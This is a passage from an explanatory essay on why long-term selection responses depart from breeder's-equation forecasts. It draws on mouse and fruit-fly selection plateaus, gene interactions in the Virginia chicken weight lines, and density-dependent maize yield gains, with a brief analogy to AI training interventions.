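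A mother also affects her offspring through her care and milk, separately from the genes she passes on. In the first ten generations of the selected lines, the genetic correlation between a mouse's own running and its maternal effect was −0.68, so genes that made mice run more also tended to make them mothers whose offspring ran less. This would slow the response, but it does not explain why the response stopped when it did, because the correlation was strong while the lines were improving and had weakened to −0.35, no longer distinguishable from zero, after they stopped.

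Careau and colleagues suggest two other explanations. Some gene variants may be most useful when a mouse carries only one copy, so selection keeps both versions of the gene and cannot raise the average further. Or the mice may be limited by how well they can shed heat, by their supply of certain fats, or by how rewarding they find running. In an earlier experiment, the selected mice ran up to 75 percent farther on a high-fat diet with added sugar. If diet sets the limit, a change of feed could end the plateau, as added nitrogen probably did for the Illinois High Protein strain.

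### Fruit flies that started responding again

Bristle number is a convenient trait for long experiments because researchers can count a fly's bristles under a microscope and breed a new generation in a few weeks. Yoo selected six replicate lines for more abdominal bristles over 86 to 89 generations. Each generation's 50 pairs of parents came from the fifth of flies with the most bristles. According to *Long-term selection for a quantitative character in large replicate populations of Drosophila* (1980), the response lasted at least 75 generations, and the total response averaged 51 times that of the first generation.

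Robertson's theory comes close to this total. He took the effective size of a fruit fly population to be about 0.55 of the actual number of parents, which gives 55 for Yoo's lines and a predicted response of about 60R₀ after 87 generations. A constant response would have given 87R₀. But the theory also predicts a smooth slowdown, and the lines did not slow smoothly. Yoo describes the pattern as "diverse and unpredictable", typically with one or more late accelerations. A forecaster using the theory would have been roughly right about the average total after 87 generations but often wrong about what a given line would do next.

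An earlier and much smaller experiment shows such accelerations in more detail. Thoday and Boam (1961), in *Regular responses to selection*, selected related lines of flies for more bristles on the side of the thorax, using only four pairs of parents per generation. Their line vg 4 had 22.8 bristles in both generation 42 and generation 60. Over the next 18 generations it gained nearly 14, reaching 36.4, before leveling off at a little over 37. Drift should have removed about 96 percent of the additive variance within 50 generations in a line with an effective size of eight, so the steady depletion of additive genes cannot explain this pattern.

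Three other lines accelerated in surprisingly similar ways. Line dp 1 rose from 19.6 to 24.2 bristles in about 20 generations, jumped to 28 by generation 24, and stopped just below 30. Thoday and Boam had started dp 2 from dp 1 in generation 9 and selected it downward for 15 generations, with no significant effect. When they selected dp 2 upward again, it jumped at the same bristle number as dp 1, after the same number of generations of upward selection. They later started dp 6 from an unselected branch of dp 2, handled it in a different part of the laboratory, and saw a similar jump.

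Stray flies from another line could have caused a jump, so Thoday and Boam tested this by adding a fly from dp 1 to one culture of dp 6. That culture averaged 26.3 bristles in the next assay, while the other three averaged 22.3 to 22.7. Contamination would therefore have shown up at once in a single culture, but the real accelerations did not begin that way. A chance mutation also seemed unlikely, because it would have had to occur in several small lines, each time as the average approached 24.

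Thoday and Boam favored recombination, the exchange of segments between the two copies of a chromosome when a female makes eggs. Suppose two neighboring genes each have a variant that raises bristle number (+) and one that does not (−). At the start, most chromosomes carry − −, and a few carry + − or − +. Selection gradually removes the − − chromosomes, so more females carry + − on one copy and − + on the other. An exchange between the genes in such a female produces a + + chromosome, which raises bristle number much more and spreads quickly. In the second paper of the series, *Regular responses to selection* (1964), Thoday, Gibson and Spickett proposed this history for dp 1, dp 2 and vg 4.

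The slow phase makes the fast one more likely. If 1 percent of eggs carry an exchange between the two genes, the chance of finding a + + chromosome among the flies counted in one generation is 17 percent when the rarer type is at its minimum frequency and 80 percent when all four mothers carry both types. Thoday and Boam doubted that this increase alone could make the jumps so regular. They also had to explain how such small lines had kept both types for dozens of generations. Linked groups of bristle and fertility genes, which Mather and Harrison had discussed in 1949, could preserve both types if flies with two copies of the same type reproduced poorly. Thoday and Boam thought the rise of vg 4 beyond 30 bristles also required interactions between genes.

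Mutation probably played a larger part in Yoo's experiment, which used more flies and ran longer. Yoo tested the six lines three times for lethal variants, which kill flies that inherit two copies. Ten were fairly common around generation 15, but only one of them appeared in later tests. Tests in generations 37 to 44 found another ten, and tests in generation 79 found 15 more that were presumably new. The most important of the later variants probably arose by mutation during the experiment.

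A lethal variant can spread under selection if a single copy raises bristle number. If every chosen parent carries one copy, a quarter of the offspring inherit two copies and die, and two-thirds of the survivors carry one copy. When the breeder again chooses only carriers, the next generation has the same composition. The line's average can therefore stand still even though the line has plenty of inherited variation and is under strong selection. If selection stops, the variant's frequency falls by half in three generations. Consistent with this mechanism, most of Yoo's lines were highly variable by the end and rapidly lost much of their gain when selection stopped. The mechanism is probably only part of the explanation, because the lethals did not always raise bristle number enough to account for how common they had become.

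### How far identical lines diverged

The four lines of running mice came from the same source population and had the same housing and selection rule. At the plateau, HR6 was 31 percent further ahead of the controls than HR3. Over the first ten generations, realized heritability was 0.25 in HR6 and 0.11 in HR8, so forecasts based on those two lines would have differed by more than a factor of two. The lines also changed in different ways. A recessive variant that halves the muscle mass of the hind limbs became more common in two of them and reached fixation in one.

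Robertson's theory predicts that lines will diverge somewhat, because drift fixes different variants in different lines. The differences should be greatest when a typical favorable variant has about an even chance of fixation. The differences among Yoo's six lines at first followed roughly this pattern, growing until about generation 25 and then leveling off. They grew again as some lines reached plateaus, and became larger than most genetic models could explain. Yoo inferred that many genes can affect bristle number but that a smaller set produced the response in any one line. Late accelerations would also increase the differences, since each depends on a rare event that may occur in one line and not another.

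Replicates let a forecaster measure this uncertainty. Error bars around one line's trend reflect how well the trend fits that line's past data, and an observer of HR8 could not have learned from them that a sister line was responding twice as fast.

### Exhausted, blocked or hidden variation

When a line stops responding, an observer cannot tell from its average alone whether it will start again. Selection may have used up the variation. Gallego and López-Fanjul (1983), in *The number of loci affecting a quantitative trait in Drosophila melanogaster*, selected flies for fewer bristles over 17 generations, and both the response and the additive variance declined quickly. Such a line needs new mutations or a cross with other stock to respond again. The running mice still had additive variance, so something was probably preventing selection from using it, and a change in diet or breeding method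 might have helped. In vg 4, the useful variation was in a form that selection could not exploit for 18 generations, until some change within the line released it.

Estimating heritability from relatives can separate the first situation from the second, but it would have given the wrong forecast for the mice. Reverse selection revealed remaining variation in the Illinois High Protein strain during its plateau. Reverse selection would have misled the breeder in dp 2, because the line did not respond to 15 generations of downward selection and then gained about six bristles under upward selection.

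Crossing two stalled lines can show whether further gains are possible, because the offspring should respond to selection again if the parents have fixed different favorable variants. When Thoday and Boam crossed dp 1 with dp 2, the offspring never rose above dp 1, which suggests that the parents were genetically similar. A line descended from crosses between dp 1, at about 30 bristles, and vg 4, at about 22, eventually reached 46. While vg 4 was still on its plateau, this cross showed that the two lines together contained the genes for a large further gain, but the breeders could not have used it to predict when vg 4 would begin to rise on its own.

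These tests require new breeding work during the plateau. Careau and colleagues consider it impossible to establish exactly why their mice stopped improving, because they would have to go back to around the time the response ended and relax selection, reverse it or cross the lines.

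## Virginia chickens: how much do interactions between genes matter?

Epistasis, or interaction between genes, can keep useful variation hidden until later, as may have happened in some of the fruit fly lines. As selection makes some variants more common, it can change the effects of others that interact with them. Two lines of chickens from Virginia are among the best-studied examples, because geneticists have crossed them and mapped many of the genome regions that make them differ. Geneticists disagree about whether a forecaster needs to know about such interactions or can rely on additive genetic variance alone.

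### How interactions change a forecast

Suppose variant A of one gene adds 1 unit to a trait, or 3 units if the individual also carries variant B of another gene. For simplicity, assume each individual carries one copy of each gene and inherits the two independently. If B has frequency p, A adds 3 units in a fraction p of its carriers and 1 unit in the rest, so its average effect is 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. The table compares this case with two others.

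| Effect of A alone | Effect of A beside B | Average effect at p = 0.1 | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |

In the first case, the effect of A more than doubles as B spreads, without any new mutation. If B also adds 1 unit alone, the spread of A strengthens B in the same way. If both variants start at a frequency of 0.1, a forecaster who assumes each keeps its starting effect of 1.2 expects a total gain of 2 × 0.9 × 1.2 = 2.16 by the time both are fixed. The population average actually rises from 0.22 to 4, a gain of 3.78. The same arithmetic would apply to training interventions that strengthen each other.

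In the second case, each variant's effect shrinks when the other is present. If A and B each add 3 units alone and 1 beside the other, the population again ends at 4, but the forecast gain is 5.04 and the actual gain is 3.42. In the third case, selection favors A while B is rare and opposes it once B is common, so the outcome depends on which variant spreads first.

Interactions can also cancel out. Suppose A adds 3 units on its own, 2 more when B is present, and 2 fewer when a third variant, C, is present. If B and C spread at the same rate, the average effect of A stays at 3. A forecaster could then ignore the interactions, even though the effect of A differs between individuals.

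Hansen (2013), in *Why Epistasis Is Important for Selection and Adaptation*, describes the same four patterns for traits that depend on many genes. Epistasis is directional when variants that raise a trait tend, on balance, to strengthen or weaken each other. Hansen gives equations for its effect, developed with Carter and Hermisson. Their leading terms are:

change in average = βVA + ½ε̄(βVA)²

change in VA caused by interactions = 2βε̄VA²

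The selection gradient, β, is the selection differential divided by the total variance, so βVA equals h²S, the response that the breeder's equation predicts. The term ε̄ measures the direction of epistasis. It is positive if variants reinforce each other, negative if they weaken each other, and zero if the interactions cancel out.

The flock in the earlier examples has VA = 30 and β = 0.1, so its predicted gain is 3 per generation. If ε̄ is 0.01, interactions add only 0.045 to the first generation's gain, too little for a breeder to notice. But they also raise the additive variance by 1.8, or 6 percent, and this increase compounds. Counting only the terms above, the flock gains about 43 over ten generations instead of 30. If ε̄ is −0.01, it gains about 24. Other changes in the genetic variance partly offset these effects, but Hansen concludes that a population with strong directional epistasis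 soon departs from the additive forecast.

### Fifty generations of selection for weight

Breeders at Virginia Polytechnic Institute founded the two lines in 1957 from a cross of seven partly inbred lines of White Plymouth Rock chickens. Each year they weighed the young birds at eight weeks and bred from heavy birds in one line and light birds in the other. They limited family size and avoided mating close relatives. The founding males averaged 878 g and the females 708 g (*Haplotype Purging after Relaxation of Selection in Lines of Chickens*). After 40 generations, the heavy line averaged 1,522 g and the light line 181 g (Wahlberg, Carlborg and colleagues, 2009, *Genetic analysis of an F2 intercross between two chicken lines divergently selected*). By generation 57, the heavy line weighed 16 times as much as the light one (Sheng, Pettersson and colleagues, 2015, *Standing genetic variation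 as a major contributor to adaptation*).

The light line's weight fell more slowly after about 30 generations, although the line still had genetic variation. Its smallest birds often died before breeding age or could not reproduce, so natural selection opposed the breeders' selection for low weight.

Such a large divergence can arise without epistasis. Sheng and colleagues put the heritability in the founding population at 0.30 and the standard deviation at 120 g. If the breeders had chosen parents at random from the heaviest third, the breeder's equation would predict a first-generation gain of 1.09 × 0.30 × 120, or about 39 g. Robertson's theory for additive genes, with an effective population size of 40, then gives a gain of about 1,240 g over 40 generations. The heavy line gained roughly 725 g. This rough calculation suggests that additive genes could have produced at least that much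 gain.

### The network around Growth9

To find the genes responsible, researchers crossed the two lines after 40 generations and then bred the offspring with each other. In the resulting generation, called the F2, variants from both lines are common and occur in many combinations, so the researchers could look for genome regions where birds with the heavy line's version weighed more. They weighed 795 F2 birds at eight weeks. Testing one region at a time, they found only one with a clearly significant effect, on chromosome 7, and named it Growth9.

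In *Epistasis and the release of genetic variation during long-term selection* (2006), Carlborg, Jacobsson and colleagues tested pairs of regions instead. They found a network of interacting regions with Growth9 at its center. The effect of Growth9 depended on other regions, mainly Growth4, Growth6 and Growth12. Wahlberg and colleagues report that the network accounted for about 45 percent of the weight difference between the lines.

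The interaction was very strong in the F2 birds. Wahlberg and colleagues compared birds with two heavy-line copies at each of the three outer regions to birds with two light-line copies at each. When both groups also had two heavy-line copies of Growth9, they differed by 314 g. With one or no heavy-line copy of it, the outer regions had no detectable effect. In this more extreme version of the first two-gene case, A alone has an effect close to zero.

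*Phenotypic evolution from genetic polymorphisms in a radial network architecture* (Le Rouzic, Siegel and Carlborg, 2007) simulated how such a network would respond to selection. Four regions with three possible genotypes each give 81 combinations, and the F2 data included birds with 77 of them. The simulation assigned each bird the average weight for its combination plus a random amount for all other influences on weight. In each generation, it created 300 birds and drew 40 parents at random from the best 100.

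The result depended heavily on the starting frequencies. When heavy-line variants were rare in the outer regions, the response was very slow and could stall well short of the best combination. When they were common, the population responded within a few generations. With intermediate frequencies, the heavy-line version of Growth9 spread first and increased the effects of the other regions. Additive variance then rose for 10 to 15 generations while the variance from interactions fell, and the response was fastest when additive variance peaked. A forecaster who relied on heritability measured at the start would have underestimated the response.

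The real heavy line shows no obvious acceleration of this kind, but that is weak evidence against the network. In the simulations, random drift made some responses look like straight lines, and adding six independent genes of small effect straightened the average response. A smooth response to selection is therefore compatible with a good deal of epistasis.

The simulations show that the network could have contributed to a steady long-term response, but not that it did so in the real lines, and they do not test this against a purely additive explanation. They take the interactions as given, along with weights for rare combinations that came from very few birds. The starting frequencies are also unknown, because no DNA survives from the founders. Le Rouzic and colleagues inferred intermediate frequencies partly because those gave a response that resembled the real one.

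### Larger crosses of the same lines

Wahlberg and colleagues repeated the search in the same F2 birds with a denser set of genetic markers. Four of the six interacting regions from the original analysis were still significant, including Growth9. Growth4 fell below the threshold, although its effect still depended strongly on Growth9. Across all the growth traits they studied, they found 15 interacting pairs, nine of which involved Growth9. The repeat search tested the markers and the statistics, but because it used the same birds, it didn't test whether the result would recur in others.

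*Replication and Explorations of High-Order Epistasis Using a Large Advanced Intercross Line* (Pettersson, Besnier and colleagues, 2011) provided a better test, using 1,529 birds from a new cross continued for eight generations. The combined effects in the network were 4.7 times as large when the interacting region carried two heavy-line copies as when it carried two light-line copies. Most of the original interactions recurred, but the network's share of the difference between the lines fell from 45 to about 30 percent. Part of this fall occurred because birds in the last generation varied less in weight. Measured in standard deviations, the network's effect fell only from 2.2 to 1.9.

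The individual interactions were less certain. Each heavy-line copy of Growth4 added 62 g in birds with the heavy-line version of Growth9 and 23 g in birds with the light-line version, with standard errors of about 17 g. For Growth12 the figures were 41 and 19 g, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the F2 data, heavy-line variants at the outer regions reduced weight in birds with the light-line version of Growth9. Simulated selection for low weight therefore often favored those variants, which was one of the more surprising results of the simulations. In the new cross, Growth4, Growth6 and Growth12 showed no such reversal.

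Pettersson and colleagues also grouped birds by their genotypes at three regions together, Growth4, Growth9 and Growth12. The heaviest of the 27 groups outweighed the lightest by 207 g, about twice the sum of the three separate effects. Comparing only the most extreme groups exaggerates the difference, and they estimated that a proper test would need at least ten times as much data.

Later studies focused on finding more regions. Sheng and colleagues examined 99 regions where the two lines had become fixed for different variants. *Low-coverage sequencing in a deep intercross of the Virginia body weight lines* (Rönneburg, Zan and colleagues, 2022) combined data from 3,327 birds across 17 generations of the cross. Neither study included interactions in its estimates of how much the regions explained.

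| Study | Generations of the cross | Regions counted | Share of line difference | Interactions included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlborg and colleagues | 2 | 4 | about 45% | yes |
| Pettersson and colleagues | 1 to 8 | 5 | about 30% | yes |
| Sheng and colleagues | 15 | 16 | about 44% | no |
| Rönneburg and colleagues | 2 to 18 | 12 | 37% | no |
| Rönneburg and colleagues, looser threshold | 2 to 18 | 42 | 59 to 84% | no |

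Later studies point to many genes with small effects rather than a few interacting genes. No region in Sheng's study changed weight by more than about 31 g per copy. Brandt, Ahsan and colleagues (2016) found in *Imputation-Based Fine-Mapping Suggests That Most QTL in an Outbred Chicken Advanced Intercross* that most of the mapped regions contain several linked genes. The estimated effect of Growth9 fell from 43.2 g per copy in Wahlberg's data to 25.6 g in Rönneburg's. Rönneburg and colleagues found the fall unsurprising, given the interactions around Growth9. Another likely reason is that researchers tend to overestimate an effect in the data where they first detect it.

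Separate effects can add up to the whole difference between two lines even when interactions are strong. In the first two-gene case, crossing a line that has neither variant with a line that has both brings each variant to a frequency of 0.5. Each variant then has an average effect of 2, and the two effects sum to 4, which is the difference between the lines. These average effects already include the benefit of the interaction. So even if 42 separate effects explain most of the difference between the chicken lines, we can't conclude that interactions are absent.

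The average weight of the cross is more informative. With the same two genes, the lines average 0 and 4 and the cross averages 1.5, below the midpoint of 2, because half of the variants are in individuals that lack the partner variant. The Virginia lines averaged 1,522 and 181 g, with a midpoint of about 852 g, but Wahlberg's F2 birds averaged only 622 g on the same diet and in the same facilities. Variants that reinforce each other would produce such a low average, but so could dominance of the light line's variants, where one copy has more than half the effect of two.

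The dependence on Growth9 has held up reasonably well, but its size is uncertain. The evidence no longer supports the simple account that four regions produced nearly half of the response.

### Mostly additive variance, changing effects

The opposing view is that interactions between genes, even where they exist, rarely matter for prediction. As Hansen describes the debate, Hill, Goddard and Visscher argued in 2008, from theory and data, that most genetic variance in complex traits should be additive. James Crow argued in 2010 that these interactions are unimportant when selection pushes a trait affected by many genes in one direction. Griffing's 1960 analysis seemed to support them, because it found that the gain from selecting favorable combinations of genes is only temporary.

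In the two-gene example, most of the genetic variance is additive even though the genes' effects change a great deal. When both variants have a frequency of 0.1, the additive variance is 0.26 and the interaction variance is 0.03, so 89 percent of the genetic variance is additive. At a frequency of 0.9, 98 percent is additive. A researcher who measured the population at either point would conclude that interactions were minor. But between the two points the effects more than double, which raises the additive variance more than fivefold, to 1.41.

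Hansen's reply to Hill, Goddard, Visscher and Crow depends on this difference between how much variance is additive now and what determines additive variance later. Griffing assumed that additive variance stays constant, which rules out the cumulative effect. When selection changes the frequency of B, it changes the effect of A for as long as B keeps its new frequency. In Hansen's two-gene model, nearly all of the extra gain from reinforcing interactions remains after selection stops.

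Measuring the interaction variance more precisely would not help a forecaster much. This variance depends on the squares of the interactions, so it is the same whether variants strengthen or weaken each other. In the example, at a frequency of 0.1, it is 0.03 whether A adds 1 alone and 3 beside B, or 3 alone and 1 beside B. The additive forecast is too low in the first case and too high in the second.

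Hansen shows that directional epistasis could matter but accepts that it may often be weak or absent. In simulations, populations whose gene interactions have no consistent direction can behave like additive ones for hundreds of generations. Crow's position holds for the next generation, since additive variance predicts that response almost perfectly. They disagree about longer forecasts, and the answer depends on how often interactions have a consistent direction.

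### When the starting variance is enough

Paixao and Barton (2016), in *The effect of gene interactions on the long-term response to selection*, worked out how far selection can eventually move a trait if interactions have no overall direction and no mutations occur. The answer depends on whether drift or selection has more influence on the frequencies of individual variants.

If drift dominates, measurements of the starting population are enough to predict the total response. For additive genes this is Robertson's limit. Barton (2016), in *How does epistasis influence the response to selection?*, gives the extended formula for animals with two copies of each gene:

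total response = 2Nₑβ × (VA + 2VAA + 4VAAA + …)

VAA is the variance from interactions between pairs of genes, and VAAA is the variance from interactions among three. In the flock with an effective size of 20, adding a VAA of 5 would raise the limit from 120 to 2 × 20 × 0.1 × (30 + 2 × 5) = 160. The first generation still gains 3, so the extra response comes later, as drift converts interaction variance into additive variance. A forecaster needs to know the size of each part of the variance but not which genes interact.

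This works because each variant's frequency barely responds to selection. When thousands of genes affect a trait, many combinations give the same value, so choosing high-scoring parents reveals little about any one gene. Barton simulated 3,000 genes with strong random interactions in populations of 100. After 100 generations, the trait's average had moved by about 11 genetic standard deviations, but additive variance was only 25 percent lower than in unselected populations.

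If selection dominates, the starting variance is no longer enough to predict the total response, because rare variants that contribute almost nothing to that variance can spread and determine the final result. Paixao and Barton find that interactions between genes can then increase the total response only if some initially unfavorable variants become favorable as others spread. Whether this happens depends on the trait value that each combination of genes produces. For random interactions, Barton judges the overall effect to be modest.

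The genes with larger effects in the Virginia lines seem to fit the second situation. If a variant adds 20 g per copy, the standard deviation is 120 g and the selection intensity is about 1.1, the variant's selective advantage s is about 0.18. With an effective population size of 40, 4Nₑs is near 30, so selection easily outweighs drift. Variants that add less than a gram would behave more as the drift formula assumes. The network around Growth9 also has a consistent direction, at least for high weight, so it doesn't meet the conditions of the result.

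Barton agrees with Hansen that consistently reinforcing interactions would accelerate the response, but asks why interactions should be biased that way. One possible reason is the scale of measurement. A gene that raises weight by 2 percent adds about 30 g to a 1,500 g bird and less than 4 g to a 180 g bird. A forecaster working in grams would see strong positive epistasis, which would disappear if weights were expressed as logarithms. Scale may partly explain the F2 birds' low average weight. It cannot explain the network, because birds with two heavy-line copies of Growth9 were on average only about 86 g (roughly 14 percent) heavier than those with two light-line copies, a difference far too small to multiply the other effects nearly fivefold.

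Simulations with different genetic maps give different results. In *Using deep learning models as a genetic architecture*, a population with complex interactions responded slowly at first but overtook one with a simpler network by generation 40, as interaction variance became additive. In *Family-based selection*, interactions of random sign slowed the response, but the populations reached a similar level after 100 generations.

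### Observations that would separate the views

The most direct test would be to measure the same variant in different genetic backgrounds. Breeders could use repeated crossing to put the light line's version of Growth9 into the heavy line, and the heavy line's version into the light line. If the effects of genes add, the swap should change weight by about the same number of grams in both lines, or by about the same percentage if the only complication is that effects grow in proportion to body weight. If the network is real and as strong as Pettersson's figures imply, the change should be several times larger in the heavy line, even as a percentage.

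Repeated measurements of additive variance would also help, but only if researchers measured gene frequencies too. Sheng's heritabilities imply that the fifteenth generation of the cross had nearly twice the additive variance of the founding population. Positive epistasis could cause such a rise, but so could the cross itself, because it brought variants from both lines to intermediate frequencies. A rare favorable variant also raises the variance as it spreads, even if its effect stays the same. To identify epistasis, researchers would have to show that the variance changed by more than the gene frequencies can explain, or that the estimated effects of particular variants changed between generations.

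Another way to test for interactions is to look at the order in which variants spread. In the simulations by Le Rouzic and colleagues, Growth9 always became fixed before the outer regions. If effects were purely additive, the order would depend only on the size of each effect, the starting frequency and chance. This test requires DNA from early generations, but nobody collected samples from the Virginia lines before generation 40. A new experiment could store blood from every generation of several replicate lines, which would also show whether the same variants spread in the same order each time.

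## Hybrid maize: gains that depend on planting density

The value of a new commercial maize hybrid depends on how farmers grow it, especially how closely they plant it, much as the effect of one genome region in the Virginia chickens seemed to depend on which others a bird carried. *Corn Yield Gains Due to Genetic and Management Improvements* (Butzen and Smith), an article from the seed company Pioneer, reports that US maize yields have risen by about 113 kg per hectare a year since 1930. Over that time breeders released new hybrids, while farmers planted more densely, used more nitrogen fertilizer and controlled weeds better. The contributions of breeding and farming are hard to separate, which makes it hard for a forecaster to extend each one on its own.

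Geneticists use the term gene-by-environment interaction when the difference between two varieties changes with the soil, weather or pests, and gene-by-management interaction when it changes with the farmer's methods.

### Duvick's side-by-side trials

A maize hybrid is a cross between inbred parent lines, so a company that has kept those lines can recreate a hybrid from the 1930s and grow it beside a current one in the same soil and weather. Donald Duvick, a breeder at Pioneer, used such trials to measure how much breeding had raised yields.

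*Heterosis decreasing in hybrids yield test inbreds* describes two of his early designs. In one, he grew 47 hybrids at three densities and nine locations over three years. For the other, he made ten hybrids for each of six decades by crossing that decade's five most widely used unrelated inbreds with each other. He grew these 60 hybrids and their parents at three densities and two locations for two years, in about 1,500 plots. Every hybrid in the second set had two inbred parents, so the industry's move away from hybrids that combined three or four inbreds did not affect the comparison.

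In the early 1990s Duvick compared 36 popular hybrids released between 1934 and 1991. Yield rose linearly, by about 74 kg per hectare for each year of release (Duvick 1997, *What is yield?*). But when he gave each plant a full square meter, the newest hybrids yielded no more than the oldest.

Pioneer's *Corn Performance at Very High Plant Populations* describes a trial, published by Duvick in 1993, that compared hybrids from the 1930s to the 1990s at about 1, 3, 5.4 and 7.9 plants per square meter. At the lowest density, hybrids from different decades yielded the same. The density that gave the highest yield increased with each era.

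Pioneer has continued the trials. The table shows Duvick's figures alongside Butzen and Smith's for hybrids released from 1930 to 2011, each grown at its best density.

| Trials | Growing conditions | Gain per year of release (kg per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| Duvick | One plant per square meter, no stress | about 0 |
| Duvick | Trials in central Iowa | 74 |
| Butzen and Smith | Typical Corn Belt conditions | 88 |
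| Butzen and Smith | Well watered | 82 to 94 |
| Butzen and Smith | Drought | 50 to 56 |

Breeders had evidently produced a plant that loses less yield when its neighbors compete with it for light, water and nitrogen, rather than one that yields more when it has plenty of room. In newer hybrids the leaves are more upright, the silks emerge sooner after the pollen is ready, fewer plants fail to form an ear, and the stalks and roots are less likely to give way. Grain protein fell over the same decades, although these breeders, unlike the Illinois breeders, were selecting for yield rather than kernel composition.

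Farmers could not have used this tolerance without other changes. *Predicting the future of plant breeding* (Cooper, Messina and colleagues, 2014) summarizes Duvick and two colleagues' 2004 explanation that denser planting became worthwhile because farmers had more nitrogen and better machinery, as well as hybrids that could stand the crowding.

Evidence from Europe fits this account less well. *Physiological adaptive traits are a potential allele reservoir for maize genetic progress* reports a similar gain at 7 and 9 plants per square meter, 101 kg per hectare per year of release. The researchers had not expected this, since those densities represent farming practice in 1960 and 2010. Duvick's densities covered a nearly eightfold range, so both results can be right if the gain depends strongly on density between very sparse and normal planting but only weakly within the range European farmers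 use.

### Why the order of changes matters

It seems reasonable to ask what share of the gain came from breeding. Suppose researchers grow an old and a new hybrid at a low and a high density, with these invented yields in tonnes per hectare:

| | Low density | High density |
|---|---|---|
| Old hybrid | 6 | 5 |
| New hybrid | 7 | 10 |

Yield rose from 6 to 10 tonnes as farms moved from the old hybrid at low density to the new one at high density. If we change the hybrid first, yield rises from 6 to 7, and denser planting then adds 3, so breeding accounts for 25 percent of the gain. If we change the density first, yield falls from 6 to 5 because the old hybrid tolerates crowding poorly, and the new hybrid then adds 5. In that order, breeding accounts for 125 percent of the gain and denser planting for −25 percent.

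Both calculations are correct. Alone, the new hybrid adds 1 tonne and denser planting subtracts 1. Together they add 4, so the whole gain comes from their interaction, and each calculation attributes it to whichever change comes second. Averaging the two orders attributes 75 percent of the gain to breeding, but splitting the interaction evenly is only a convention. Pioneer's method is to grow each hybrid at its best density, which means comparing 6 tonnes with 10 and attributing the whole gain to breeding. If the new hybrid had added 2 tonnes at either density, the order would not matter.

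More trials would not settle what share of the gain comes from the new hybrid, because the yields of both hybrids at both densities are already known. A forecaster can get a definite answer by asking about a particular change. Switching to the new hybrid adds 1 tonne on a farm that stays at low density and 5 tonnes on a farm that already plants densely. The same ambiguity arises for AI training interventions whose benefit grows with computation.

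### Published estimates of breeding's share

Duvick's 2005 review, *The Contribution of Breeding to Yield Advances in Maize*, attributes about half of the gain to breeding and half to management, and argues that neither could have achieved it alone. Older estimates of breeding's share are similar. Tollenaar and Lee, in *Genetic yield improvement stress tolerance maize*, cite 40 to 60 percent from side-by-side trials and 58 percent for Minnesota between 1930 and 1980. More recent estimates vary much more.

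| Study | Setting | Share credited to breeding | What the study holds fixed | Where the gain from density goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butzen and Smith | Iowa, 1963–2011 | 75% | Trial sites and methods, except density | Breeding |
| Butzen and Smith | Irrigated Nebraska, 1965–2011 | 71% | The same | Breeding |
| *Historical increases in plant density increased vegetative maize* | Hybrids of 1983–2017, total plant weight | 58% | Density, at today's level | Split |
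| Rizzo and colleagues | Irrigated Nebraska, 2005–2018 | 13% | Hybrids and methods, when estimating the effect of climate | Agronomy |

The 58 percent comes from growing the same 18 hybrids in two ways. At today's density of 8.1 plants per square meter, total plant weight rose by 107 kg per hectare for each later year of release. With each hybrid at the density typical of its own decade, starting from 4.7, it rose by 185 kg. Dividing 107 by 185 gives breeding's share. This calculation changes density before hybrids, so any interaction between the two counts toward breeding. Comparing the hybrids at 4.7 plants per square meter could have given a different share, and Duvick's results suggest a lower one, at least for grain.

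The lowest estimate of breeding's contribution comes from *Climate and agronomy, not genetics, underpin recent maize yield gains* (Rizzo, Monzon and colleagues, 2022). The researchers used farmers' reports from about 3,000 irrigated fields a year, where yields rose by roughly 186 kg per hectare annually. They first ran a crop model with each year's weather while keeping hybrids and farming methods constant. The simulated yield rose by 89 kg a year, mainly because cooler weather gave the grain longer to fill, which left 97 kg for technology. They then surveyed 268 farmers about changes in their methods and multiplied each change by a published estimate of its effect. Extra nitrogen accounted for 50 kg, denser planting for 28, and all the changes together for 73. They attributed the remaining 24 kg, or 13 percent of the total, to breeding.

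Rizzo and colleagues acknowledge that some of the benefit of denser planting could count as genetic tolerance to crowding. If we credit all 28 kg of that benefit to breeding, breeding's contribution rises from 24 to 52 kg, its share of the total gain from 13 to 28 percent, and its share of the technology gain from about a quarter to just over half. The published effects also come mostly from farm records and on-farm trials, presumably with fairly modern hybrids, so they would include whatever those hybrids add to the response.

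Accounting explains only part of the disagreement, because 52 kg is still well below the 88 kg that Butzen and Smith report under irrigation. The periods and the weather also differ. Rizzo and colleagues note that two teams with high estimates conceded that the last 20 years of their data could support a much smaller gain, or none. Butzen and Smith attribute only about 1 kg a year to weather between 1950 and 2011. A climate trend measured over 14 years may include a run of good seasons that a forecaster should not assume will continue.

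Side-by-side trials of old and new hybrids are biased in both directions. Breeders selected the newer hybrids under something close to today's climate and farming methods, which puts old hybrids at a disadvantage and exaggerates the gain. But hybrids engineered to resist the European corn borer have nearly eliminated the pest in many areas, so old hybrids in recent trials suffer less damage from it despite lacking that resistance, which understates the gain. Rizzo and colleagues emphasize the first bias, while Butzen and Smith, whose employer sells hybrids, emphasize the second. In a 2022 paper summarized by Science Societies, Messina and colleagues object that some other recent studies did not properly account for the contribution of hybrids.

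Rizzo and colleagues found gains of 0.68 percent a year from all technology and 0.17 percent from breeding. Both are well below earlier predictions by forecasters who expected biotechnology to speed up breeding and yield potential to rise by 2 to 3.6 percent a year.

Yields have not stalled so far since farmers stopped planting more densely, so a forecaster who expected them to would also have been wrong. Densities in the central Corn Belt have stayed at roughly 7 to 8 plants per square meter since 2015, according to the University of Kentucky, and *Commercial Maize Seeding Rates Look to Have Hit a Ceiling* (Zhao, Hennessy and Lindsey) describes the same halt. Yet yields in 2025 were about 1,570 kg per hectare above the 2014–2016 average. A single harvest may owe a lot to good weather, but the figure suggests that gains can continue at a constant density. *Analysis of Long Term Study Indicates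 Both Agronomic Optimal Plant Density* also suggests this, attributing only 8.5 to 17 percent of the yield gain to density and part of the rest to higher yield per plant. This need not contradict Duvick, because a hybrid that tolerates crowding better will yield more per plant in a crowded field even if its yield at wide spacing is unchanged.

### From trial plots to farms

Breeders select in trials, but the gain that matters is on farms. Cooper, Powell and colleagues (2023), in *Extending the breeder's equation to take aim at the target population*, add this step to the prediction:

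R = i × r × r_G × σ_A

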